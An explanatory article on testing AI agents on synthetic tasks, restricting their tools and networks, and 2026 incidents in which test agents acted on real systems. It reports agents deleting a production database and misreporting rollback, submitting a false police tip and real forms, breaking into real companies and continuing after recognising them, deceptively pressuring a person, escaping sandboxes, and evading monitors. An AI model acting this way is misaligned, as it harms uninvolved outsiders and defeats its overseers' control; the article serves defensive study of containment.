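# Testing AI agents on synthetic tasks, and limiting their actions, before they get tools that act on outside systems

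## How an AI agent acts on outside systems, and three ways to limit it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step and other software carries it out. The model itself only produces text, but it can change things in the world once a developer connects it to tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model calls them. A tool might search a database, send a message or move money. An external action affects a system or person outside the test environment, and a tool that performs one is an external-action tool. Many external actions are hard to undo, and some are impossible to undo. Developers may therefore start an agent on synthetic tasks, which use invented data and simulated or dummy systems so that no result reaches a real party. When the agent later works on live systems, which real people or organisations rely on, developers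 can restrict which actions it may take and make sure that repeating an action does no further harm.

A customer-service agent for an online shop might have tools to look up orders, issue refunds and send email. A customer might write that a $40 kettle arrived broken and ask for a refund.

### The path of a tool call

Before the conversation starts, the software gives the model a list of the tools it can use. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a unique name and a schema that describes the arguments it accepts. The model decides when to call a tool. Here it reads the customer's message and writes a structured request that contains the name of the lookup tool and order number 5117 as the argument.

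The request has no effect outside the model until the software around it, often called the harness, runs the function. The harness first checks that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema, then applies any rules the developer has set. The function queries the order database, and the harness adds the result (one kettle, $40, delivered on Tuesday) to the text the model works from. The model then requests a $40 refund on order 5117. The harness repeats the same steps, and this time a payment company moves money. A third request sends the customer an email.

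The check in the middle is where a developer can stop a bad action. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's access design from the network company Cloudflare, has the harness first assemble the complete request, including the operation, the resource and the recipient. The harness then freezes the request, gets a decision on it, and executes exactly what it froze. If a later step could still fill in the recipient, the check would have approved a different action from the one taken. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* warns that developers validate the values users type but skip the values the model writes, because they assume a model cannot produce malformed ones. The refund amount in the kettle case is a value the model writes.

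Passwords and keys need the same care. In NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model*, a separate program holds them and makes the call on the agent's behalf, so they never enter the agent's own process. The shop's model could then request a refund but could not use a key it had come across to log in to the payment company by another route.

### Reading, writing and undoing

When an agent looks up an order, it only reads data. A mistaken lookup changes nothing, but it can put a stranger's address into the model's working text, and a later email can then send that address to someone outside the shop. Issuing refunds and sending emails are write actions. Some are easy to reverse. If the agent marks the wrong order as "refunded", an employee can change the status back. Money sent to the wrong person is harder to recover, since getting it back may depend on that person or a bank. An email can't be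 undone once the customer has read it.

The protocol lets a server mark some of these differences by labelling a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent (safe to call again with the same arguments) or open-world (in contact with outside parties). According to a post on these labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026), software should assume that an unlabelled tool writes, may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and contacts outside parties. "Destructive" is the opposite of "additive" here, so an action can be irreversible without being destructive. Sending an email, for example, adds a message and destroys nothing, so a harness that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would send it without asking. To catch it, the harness would also have to check the open-world label. The labels are also only hints. A server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files, and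 the post advises developers to rely on deterministic controls for real guarantees.

NVIDIA's baseline lets the agent get closer to the irreversible step. The agent may search, read and draft an email, but a person reviews the draft before it is sent and any change to a record before it is made. In the shop, the agent would prepare the whole reply about the kettle and stop just before issuing the refund and sending the email. NVIDIA also requires human review whenever the agent handles untrusted data, which surely includes a customer's message, so on a strict reading nearly everything this agent does would go to a reviewer. Silverlock argues against having a person approve every step, because people who see a stream of harmless requests start to click without reading. He would keep human judgment for new kinds of task and a few high-risk actions, so more would depend on the rules that software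 applies by itself.

### Instructions and enforced restrictions

The easiest limit to add is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never refund more than $100". This influences what the model writes but doesn't change the refund tool, which will still pay $400 if it receives a request for that amount. A restriction enforced in the harness, the credentials or the network applies whatever the model writes.

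In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform on which an AI agent builds and runs software. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change. According to SaaStr, the only source for the number of warnings, the agent had received eleven in capital letters when it deleted the production database, which held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Nothing enforced the freeze, and development and live use shared one database. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but his post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, reports that the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July, called it "unacceptable" and announced an automatic separation of development and production databases. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now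 cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy, although structural changes made in development still reach production when the user approves them at publication. Masad also promised a planning-only mode (Fortune, 2025), which Replit introduced that September (Replit, 2025). SaaStr doubted that such a mode would enforce a freeze. Replit's newer guidance has users ask for a plan in plain language, "without a separate mode", and tell the agent explicitly if they want no implementation, so that part of the repair seems to depend on an instruction again.

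Silverlock writes that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." He grants that instructions help shape behaviour, and a shop should still include its refund policy in the prompt. Instructions can make bad requests rarer, but a restriction limits what those requests can do, provided that every route to the live system passes through it. AWS ranks agent deployments on five levels of maturity, and the lowest level is for those that leave authorisation to the agent's own reasoning.

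### Synthetic tasks

*τ-bench* (2024), a test suite for customer-service agents, is close to the kettle case. It gives an agent an invented order database, tools that read from it and write to it, and a written policy to follow. A second language model plays the customer, working from instructions that the agent cannot see. The suite scores each conversation as

r = r_action × r_output, where r is either 0 or 1.

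The first factor is 1 only if the final database exactly matches the one correct outcome. The second is 1 only if the agent's replies contain all the information the customer needed. An agent that refunds the wrong order scores 0 because the final database is wrong, but no one loses any money. The developer can then change the prompt or the tools and run the same case again.

A synthetic task can expose an unknown error where it does no harm. It does not prevent the same error later, and it can reveal only what its designers built into it. The scoring can also miss errors. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes the check on the agent's replies as a search for matching strings of text, so a reply that contains the right figure and a false promise could still pass. An unwanted email that leaves no trace in the database would not lower the first factor of the score.

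The simulated customers are a larger worry. *Lost in Simulation* used the suite's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks and concluded that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared people with simulated users on the same 165 tasks and measured differences in their behaviour, including in communication and clarification. Some of the tasks are faulty as well. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart to the suite, reports that even after revisions τ-bench contains tasks that no agent can solve or that lack a single settled answer, and that its way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. Synthetic tests are still useful, but a bad score is stronger evidence than a good one, since an agent that refunds the wrong order for a simulated customer will probably do it for a real one. Developers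 can narrow the gap between tests and real use with shadow mode, in which the agent handles real cases while software records its proposed actions without carrying them out.

### Allowlists

An action allowlist names the actions an agent may take, and the harness refuses everything else. The shop's list would have three entries. If a confusing or misleading message from a customer leads the model to request the deletion of order 5117, the harness refuses because deletion is not on the list. The developer does not have to foresee that particular mistake, as they would with a list of forbidden actions.

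A network allowlist works one level lower. It names the destinations that the agent's environment may contact, such as the order database, the payment company and the mail server. Each list covers gaps in the other. According to Silverlock, careful checks on tool calls are useless if the agent can open a connection to any address on the internet, and the network should still block a request that gets through because of a bug in the harness. However, the network layer can usually identify where a connection goes but often cannot read what it carries, so it may be unable to distinguish a $40 refund from a $4,000 one sent to the same payment company.

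An allowlist does not stop an agent from misusing a permitted action. When the list includes issuing refunds, a refund to the wrong customer still goes through. Developers can narrow an entry with argument constraints, which are rules on the values the agent may use in an allowed action. One such rule is a maximum amount, though a $100 cap would still allow a mistaken $40 refund.

Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination, even if each is harmless alone. The Model Context Protocol's post discusses a warning by the programmer Simon Willison about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources and a way to send information out. Language models cannot reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions planted in a document or an email. The shop's agent has all three capabilities with only three tools, because it reads customer records, reads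 whatever customers write, and sends email. It could therefore follow a planted request for somebody else's order history using only permitted actions. Silverlock proposes reducing permissions as a task proceeds. When the agent asks for protected data, the harness holds back the response until the routes by which the agent could send that data elsewhere are closed. He concedes that this will also block some legitimate work. The loss could be considerable for a customer-service agent, which has to write to customers about their own orders.

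### Idempotent operations

An operation is idempotent if carrying it out several times leaves the same result as carrying it out once. Write x for the state of a system and f for the operation. Then f is idempotent when

f(f(x)) = f(x) for every x.

Let f set the status of order 5117 to "refunded". Whatever the status was before, it is "refunded" after one run or two, so f is idempotent. Now let g pay the customer $40, and let x be the total the shop has paid out before g runs. One run gives g(x) = x + 40 and two runs give g(g(x)) = x + 80, so g is not idempotent.

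An agent may repeat an action for ordinary reasons. Suppose the payment company pays the $40 but its confirmation gets lost. The harness gets no answer, which could mean the payment failed or succeeded. Retrying is sensible after a failure, but here it pays the customer twice. MDN's *Idempotent*, a reference entry for web developers, explains that an idempotent request is safe to retry when it's unclear whether the first attempt succeeded. The web standard defines requests that replace or delete a named item as idempotent, but it doesn't guarantee this for the type commonly used to add a new item, and nothing forces a server to follow the standard.

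Repeating a request can also leave the system in the same state but return a different reply. For example, a second request to delete a record typically returns "not found" because the record is already gone. A model that mistakes this reply for a failure could go on to try something else.

Small differences in wording can determine whether an action is idempotent. "Cancel order 5117" is idempotent, but "cancel this customer's latest order" may cancel a different order each time. A sequence of idempotent steps also need not be idempotent as a whole. Suppose the agent copies the delivery address onto the invoice and then changes the delivery address to a new one. Each step is safe to repeat on its own, but running the whole sequence twice puts the new address on the invoice, whereas running it once puts the old one there.

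A payment request is safe to repeat if it carries an idempotency key, an identifier that the receiver uses to recognise a repeat and decline to pay again. The receiver cannot tell from the key whether the first payment was correct. If the agent refunds $40 to the wrong customer, then notices the mistake and refunds the right one, the shop has paid $80, because both requests were valid and neither repeated the other.

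## Tests that reached real websites and organisations in 2026

During a test, a refund to the wrong customer costs money only if the refund tool is connected to a real payment company. In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents had acted on real websites and computer systems during tests. Some had live internet access because the testers wanted realistic conditions. Others had it by mistake, in tests that the designers believed were sealed off from the internet.

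On 9 October, Anthropic described four categories of milder cases involving its Claude models in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used outside services to get around limits in its tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, partly at their request.

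Most of these cases began with an obstacle. In one, a public tool for scientific analysis on a university's server returned only an error message, and Claude Mythos Preview then ran its own commands on that server. Clubic's *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* translates a passage in which Anthropic calls this behaviour persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The company blames reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for completing tasks. If training rewards a workaround by mistake, the model may try the same approach elsewhere. Anthropic also concedes that in many cases its instructions were ambiguous or impossible to follow.

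Nobody outside the companies knows how many such cases there are. Anthropic gave no count, according to 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese article that relays Washington Post reporting. In late September, Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) relayed an Axios story, based on unnamed sources, about reviews at OpenAI, Anthropic and outside research groups. The "tens of thousands" in that story include failed attempts and tests in which researchers tried to provoke misbehaviour, so the figure is a poor measure of how often agents affect outsiders.

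### Three kinds of form

Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and contained the police department's form for tips. On 18 July the model submitted a tip claiming to remember someone matching the description near the street named on the page. It left the name and contact fields empty. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the police website flagged the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

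Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. That seems plausible given the task, but the police still received a false tip. The instructions forbade Claude to log in, create an account, enter personal data or buy anything, but included nothing about forms. An action allowlist that permitted only reading pages would have blocked the submission, though it would also have prevented many of the example tasks.

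In another run, the instructions did cover the case. The same model was told to stop before submitting an online form but submitted it anyway, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The submit button had not been disabled. Replit's production database had accepted a deletion during a code freeze because nothing blocked that action either.

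In the remaining case, an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice version of a government form as a synthetic task. When the practice form failed to open, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the agency's real website and submitted the real form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* adds that this happened several times in the same evaluation. The designers had left the real website reachable. If they had blocked it, losing the practice form would only have caused a failed run.

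The US State Department has separately confirmed that an Anthropic model sent 20 visa applications through the public form on its website. All 20 were incomplete, so the department did not process them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic did not name the agency in the practice-form case, so it is unclear whether these applications were part of it. Sources also disagree on the dates. The conservative outlet PJ Media, in *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers.* (2026), puts 19 of the applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026, whereas HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts all of them in 2026. If PJ Media's dates are right, more than a year passed before Anthropic told the department about most of them.

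### Why a test error should have no outside victim

Developers test an agent because they do not know what it will do, so they should expect some tests to go wrong. That is acceptable as long as any harm falls only on the developer. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* compares harmless internal testing to employees crashing trucks in a closed arena, where they can hurt only themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says in the same article that AI testing is more like a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not on board.

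The Philadelphia police had not agreed to take part in a test, could not prepare for it, and gained nothing from it. Anthropic would probably have learned the same lesson from a synthetic version. Haiku 4.5 could have written the same tip and pressed the same button on a dummy copy of the page, and Anthropic would have seen from the transcript that the instructions lacked a rule about forms.

These cases caused hardly any harm, partly because of luck and other people's defences. A police spam filter stopped the tip, and the visa applications failed because they were incomplete, though a more capable agent might have completed them.

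A more serious objection is that dummies may be unrealistic. Real websites have broken links and confusing layouts that a dummy may lack, and a model may behave differently if it notices that a test is artificial. A developer who tests only on dummies could release an agent whose first serious mistakes affect customers. This is a good reason to add live tests, with few permissions, once the agent has stopped making the mistakes that a dummy can reveal, but a poor reason to start with them.

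### The ban on live access in Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic had already switched off live internet access for cybersecurity tests and some other high-risk evaluations. In October it extended this restriction to all its internal evaluations. It stopped running some public test suites, moved others to offline versions, and rebuilt others so that their tasks no longer reach live websites. OpenAI has also moved testing offline.

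The ban is to last until Anthropic has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring reliably detect this kind of behaviour, according to the statement quoted by HuffPost Greece. This is a promotion criterion, the evidence a developer requires before giving an agent more access. It includes no numerical threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how many missed cases Anthropic would tolerate.

The ban applies only to evaluations, so it would not have prevented an incident during Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos 5. Clubic reports that the model obtained a state agency's data without paying the fee while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. Anthropic's other measures might have prevented this, since it has tightened the limits on some of its web tools and built software to detect and block the behaviours it described.

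### What success on known cases is worth

According to The Tribune, Anthropic tested the new detection software on the cases in its report, and the software blocked all of them. This is mildly good news, since a miss would have been alarming, but it is much weaker evidence that the software would block cases nobody has seen yet.

Suppose the software misses a share p of all future cases, and suppose the n known cases were a random sample of the future ones. The chance that it blocks every known case is then

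(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.25 and n = 10, this comes to about 0.06, so software that misses a quarter of cases would still get a perfect score on ten of them about 6% of the time. A hundred cases would give much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not said how many it used.

Assuming a random sample is also too generous. Anthropic had read the cases before it built the software, so it knew what to look for. The known cases are also only those that its searches found. If the searches missed some kind of misbehaviour, the test won't include it, and the new software may well miss it too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges a similar problem with fixed tests based on known failures, and treats what those tests show about unfamiliar situations as a central research question.

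Anthropic had run into this problem a few weeks earlier, while investigating more serious incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, turned up in August. Anthropic's September assessment describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

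Anthropic also tested several monitors on the incidents it had studied closely. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

### Simulated targets with real names

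All four incidents took place in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' cybersecurity skills. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a simulated network to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude did have access because a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open, and neither company noticed.

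In one exercise, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, and in four separate runs it found the real company on the internet and broke into its systems. It obtained credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to the September assessment, it also deleted records. In all four runs, the model carried on even after it eventually recognised that the company was real.

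OpenAI (2026) reported a very similar case on 4 August. The name of a fictional target in an Irregular exercise matched a real domain, and OpenAI's model broke into the real website. The model also found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way. Irregular also told OpenAI of related incidents with other laboratories' models in the same testing environment. According to 24h, Google and Meta have also reported similar incidents.

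The other Anthropic incidents did not depend on a shared name:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful code to a public software repository. The code was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model then got into more of that company's systems.
- An internal research model could not reach its fictional target, looked for others and broke into a real company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.
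- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic contacted the first three organisations in July and reached two, neither of which had noticed anything. The first search had found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer who tried the same environment a few hundred times would most likely have seen nothing wrong.

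In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had been told that it was in a simulation and seemed to believe it. But by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger hints that its surroundings were real, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped only by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

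A developer cannot count on a model to notice that a simulation is not fully isolated. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### Three checks before a run

The easiest precaution is to give fictional companies web addresses with endings such as .test, .example or .invalid. Internet standards reserve these endings so that nobody can register a public website under them, which means the address cannot belong to a real company. The agent could still search for the company's name and find a real business that uses it, so designers should check the name too. The precaution works properly only if the agent cannot search the live internet.

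That requires blocking outbound traffic, which would have stopped all the Irregular incidents. The test environment needs a network allowlist that contains only the dummy systems. The list has to be kept outside the machines the agent controls, or the agent might change it. It also has to cover every machine the agent can reach. In the Anthropic incidents, the open connection was on machines that Claude accessed as part of the exercise.

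A connection test then checks whether the block works. The developer repeats it before each run because someone may have changed a setting since the last one. A small program inside the environment tries to contact an outside server that the developer owns, by every route the agent could use. If any attempt succeeds, the run does not start. Anthropic wrote that carefully validating all internet paths before the evaluations would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

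Who does the checking also matters. Each company in the Irregular case seems to have relied on the other's understanding of the set-up. A source told Axios that companies and evaluators had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

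A connection test finds only routes out that are already open. In July, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, and such an environment could have passed the test an hour earlier. Developers therefore also need to monitor traffic during the run and be able to stop it.

### Internet access left on deliberately

On 25 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, began a series of runs in which agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker. It had also switched off the classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, to measure what the models could do without them.

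AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol used real accounts and services outside the simulated network, and exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. OpenAI reports no evidence that any real system contacted that server. In another case, a model tried to pressure a real person into approving something. According to KRDO, AISI said it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person. KRDO also reports that there was no evidence of real-world harm.

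Unlike the prompts given to Claude in the Irregular incidents, AISI's prompt specified which networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. Some of the agents still went outside that scope. The prompt did not explain how they could use the open internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

AISI found at least one unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, for these models on this task with the internet on and the classifiers off. If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 14%. They may not have been fully independent, because GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view.

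The 8% figure does not estimate how often these models misbehave for ordinary users, because the prompt told the agents to attack computer systems, which few users do, and AISI had removed safeguards that the released models have. Anthropic's September tests suggest that such safeguards matter, since the classifiers of one of its released models would have blocked the three main Irregular incidents. The figure also does not measure harm, because it counts a failed attempt to set up a server the same as a successful deception. It cannot be used to rank the two developers without the number of runs for each model.

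The figure does support a judgement about containment. Testers who remove a model's safeguards have to rely on the environment to limit what it does, but AISI had opened the environment too. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. By then the agents had acted on outside services.

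AISI could have supplied the tools from a local copy and blocked everything else. Its agents could complete the exercise without the outside accounts and services that GPT-5.6 Sol used. This would have made the exercise somewhat less realistic, because a human attacker can search the whole internet for a tool that no tester thought to include.

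## OpenAI's offline environment for training and testing agents

For some tests, OpenAI blocked its agents' internet access and left open only a package service on its own network, from which programs download the software components they need. In July 2026, agents under test reached the internet through that service and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that four other services were affected. By October, OpenAI had moved the training of its strongest models, and most of their testing, onto stored copies of web pages.

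### What a permitted service can reach

A network allowlist controls which connections the agent's environment can open. It does not control where the machines at the other end can connect. The package service had internet access of its own so that it could download packages, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains. Let A be the set of permitted services, and let R(s) be everything that a service s can contact. In the worst case the agent can affect

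A ∪ R(s₁) ∪ R(s₂) ∪ …, with one term for every service in A,

and then whatever those places can contact in turn. If A contains a single package service and that service can contact any address, a list with one entry amounts to the whole internet.

Sometimes this happens without any flaw. The online shop in the kettle case permits three destinations, and one of them is a mail server, which passes messages to anybody with an email address. In contrast, OpenAI meant the package service to use its internet access only for downloads. A developer who puts a service on the list is relying on its software to have no flaw an agent could use, including flaws that nobody has found yet. OpenAI had tested this environment beforehand, but the package service still had such a flaw.

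A developer can shrink R(s). For example, staff could fill the package store with components they have checked, then disconnect it while agents run. An agent would have to manage without any component missing from the store.

After July, OpenAI removed some connections but kept others for metrics, logging and authentication (checking who is asking for access), according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When OpenAI later had its own agents attack these services, they found weaknesses in almost every one, each of which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched software, tightened the network restrictions and informed the vendors.

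Some invented numbers show why this finding matters. Suppose an environment permits ten services, and each has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that lets an agent out. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one service has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. OpenAI's newer network controls add a second barrier, so compromising one service should not be enough for an agent to get out. If that barrier also fails 5% of the time, independently of the first, the chance drops to 1 − 0.9975¹⁰, or about 2.5%. But if nearly every service has a usable flaw, the first barrier stops almost nothing and the chance returns to about 40%. In that case, removing services helps more than adding another layer of the same quality.

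### The July halt and the review of workloads

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Fairly soon it restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each workload, such as a training run or a batch of tests, to decide whether it could safely resume. Some workloads resumed under new controls, and others needed changes first.

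Each project stays off until somebody has checked it, as with an allowlist. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. It set the strictest requirements for cybersecurity work and for Astra, a model then in development that it thought might have critical hacking abilities. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. When it announced this on 18 August, a significant number of workloads and its largest planned reinforcement-learning run were still waiting.

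OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which before July had covered many training runs but not the evaluations in which the incident happened. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Anthropic similarly tested its detection software on cases it had already read.

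In the new system, detectors that use little compute run continuously and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### The September pause

OpenAI was already using its offline environment before announcing it on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. In a statement the same day, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said an agent had escaped from the environment on 20 September.

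In an ordinary research task, the agent had to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a public blog post, using only stored pages. The search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent tried to reach other search engines and failed. It eventually got a question through to a public chatbot because the network restrictions were misconfigured.

An India.com article, *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, quotes OpenAI on its safety case, the argument that the run was safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the monitor did flag the behaviour in under 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. The automatic stop did not work, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half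 hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. The delay hardly mattered for a question to a chatbot, but an agent submitting forms could have sent hundreds in that time.

OpenAI also reported that the training reward had correctly penalised the behaviour. A penalty comes after the act, so a model in training may have to do the wrong thing, perhaps many times, before it learns not to. The environment therefore has to make those attempts harmless.

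OpenAI abandoned training that model. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

### Attacking the environment before the restart

During the pause, OpenAI assembled teams of agents from the models it considered best at hacking and had them attack isolated copies of its infrastructure. It gave the agents code, configuration details, and goals such as reaching an outside server. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Besides the weaknesses in permitted services, the agents found ways out of virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer) and hidden channels between agents that OpenAI had tried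 to keep apart. OpenAI fixed what they found, contributed repairs to open-source software, and restarted frontier training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident.

This is much better evidence than a passed connection test, because the attackers had advantages that an agent in ordinary training lacks, including the configuration details and an explicit instruction to get out.

OpenAI reported no route that the agents "could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". That wording doesn't rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors noticed, so the claim depends heavily on the monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched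 every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

The test's value also depends on how capable the attackers are, and OpenAI accepts that stronger models may find weaknesses its current ones missed. It has reserved computing power for continuous attacks and now includes the results in the safety cases used to decide whether training can proceed.

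### Inside the offline environment

Agents in the offline environment still have browsers, code environments and computer-use tools, which let a model operate software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. They need these tools because many of OpenAI's models will power products such as Dots, an agent that browses and uses apps for people. But their browsers now load stored pages instead of live sites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes a collection of indexed and cached web material. OpenAI has saved the pages in advance and made them searchable, so an agent can search them and open the results without contacting the original sites. Simulated internet environments supplement the stored pages, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*.

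An agent may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. Some tasks require communication because one agent delegates part of the work to another. Agents on unrelated tasks don't need to communicate, and if they could, one that found a weakness could share it with the rest. A developer who considers only what a single agent could do will underestimate the risk if agents can pool their discoveries.

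In OpenAI's offline environment, a sandbox restricts what the model's code can do, a virtual machine separates that code from the underlying computer, and network controls cut the cluster off from the public internet. The separation is incomplete because staff need some outside connections to run and monitor experiments, so "offline" refers only to what the agents are allowed to reach.

### One browsing task on stored pages

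Suppose an agent has to find out which replacement lid fits a certain kettle, check that the manufacturer has it in stock, and order two through a form for trade customers.

A cached copy tests the first part well. The agent has to choose search terms, pick the manufacturer's page over an unreliable forum post, and match the model number. The pages stay the same from run to run, so a developer can compare two versions of the agent fairly, which is difficult on the live web because pages change. The developer can also add a page with a planted instruction, such as one to send the customer's address to a stranger, and see whether the agent follows it without anyone receiving the address.

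The stock check is harder to test because the cached page doesn't change. The page may show that four lids were available when OpenAI saved it. The agent can read that number correctly, but the test can't show whether it would notice if the lids sold out while it was filling in the order. A developer could save several versions of the page and switch between them, but that would only test changes somebody had thought of.

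An agent can't log in through a stored login page, because there is no server behind it to check a password or keep the user signed in. The designers can build a dummy server with an invented account. Real sites also send codes to phones, end sessions after ten minutes and lock accounts after failed attempts, and the designers have to add each of these features to the dummy server if they want the agent to encounter them.

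On the order form, the developer can record what the agent would have submitted and check the part number, quantity and address. This catches a large share of the mistakes that matter, including submitting the order when the instructions said to stop. It doesn't test how the agent handles a real manufacturer's reply, which might reject the postcode, ask for a tax number, or arrive two days later with a question. A dummy form can return an error or withhold a confirmation, which would be a good test of whether the agent orders twice, but it won't produce the odd answer that an employee might write.

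Stored pages also create more dead ends, because some links lead to pages that nobody saved, and agents have tended to act outside their limits when they were stuck. In September the search results were useless. In the July evaluation, the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Designers can reduce this risk by checking that the stored pages contain the answer, or by giving credit to an agent that reports it could not find one. OpenAI is now training models with graders that reward them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

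### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI reports substantial engineering work and "great cost and delays" to its research, without giving a sum. The two pauses, two weeks in summer and eleven days in September, add up to about 25 days for any model they both affected. Ongoing monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, according to OpenAI, though the figure varies a lot between workloads.

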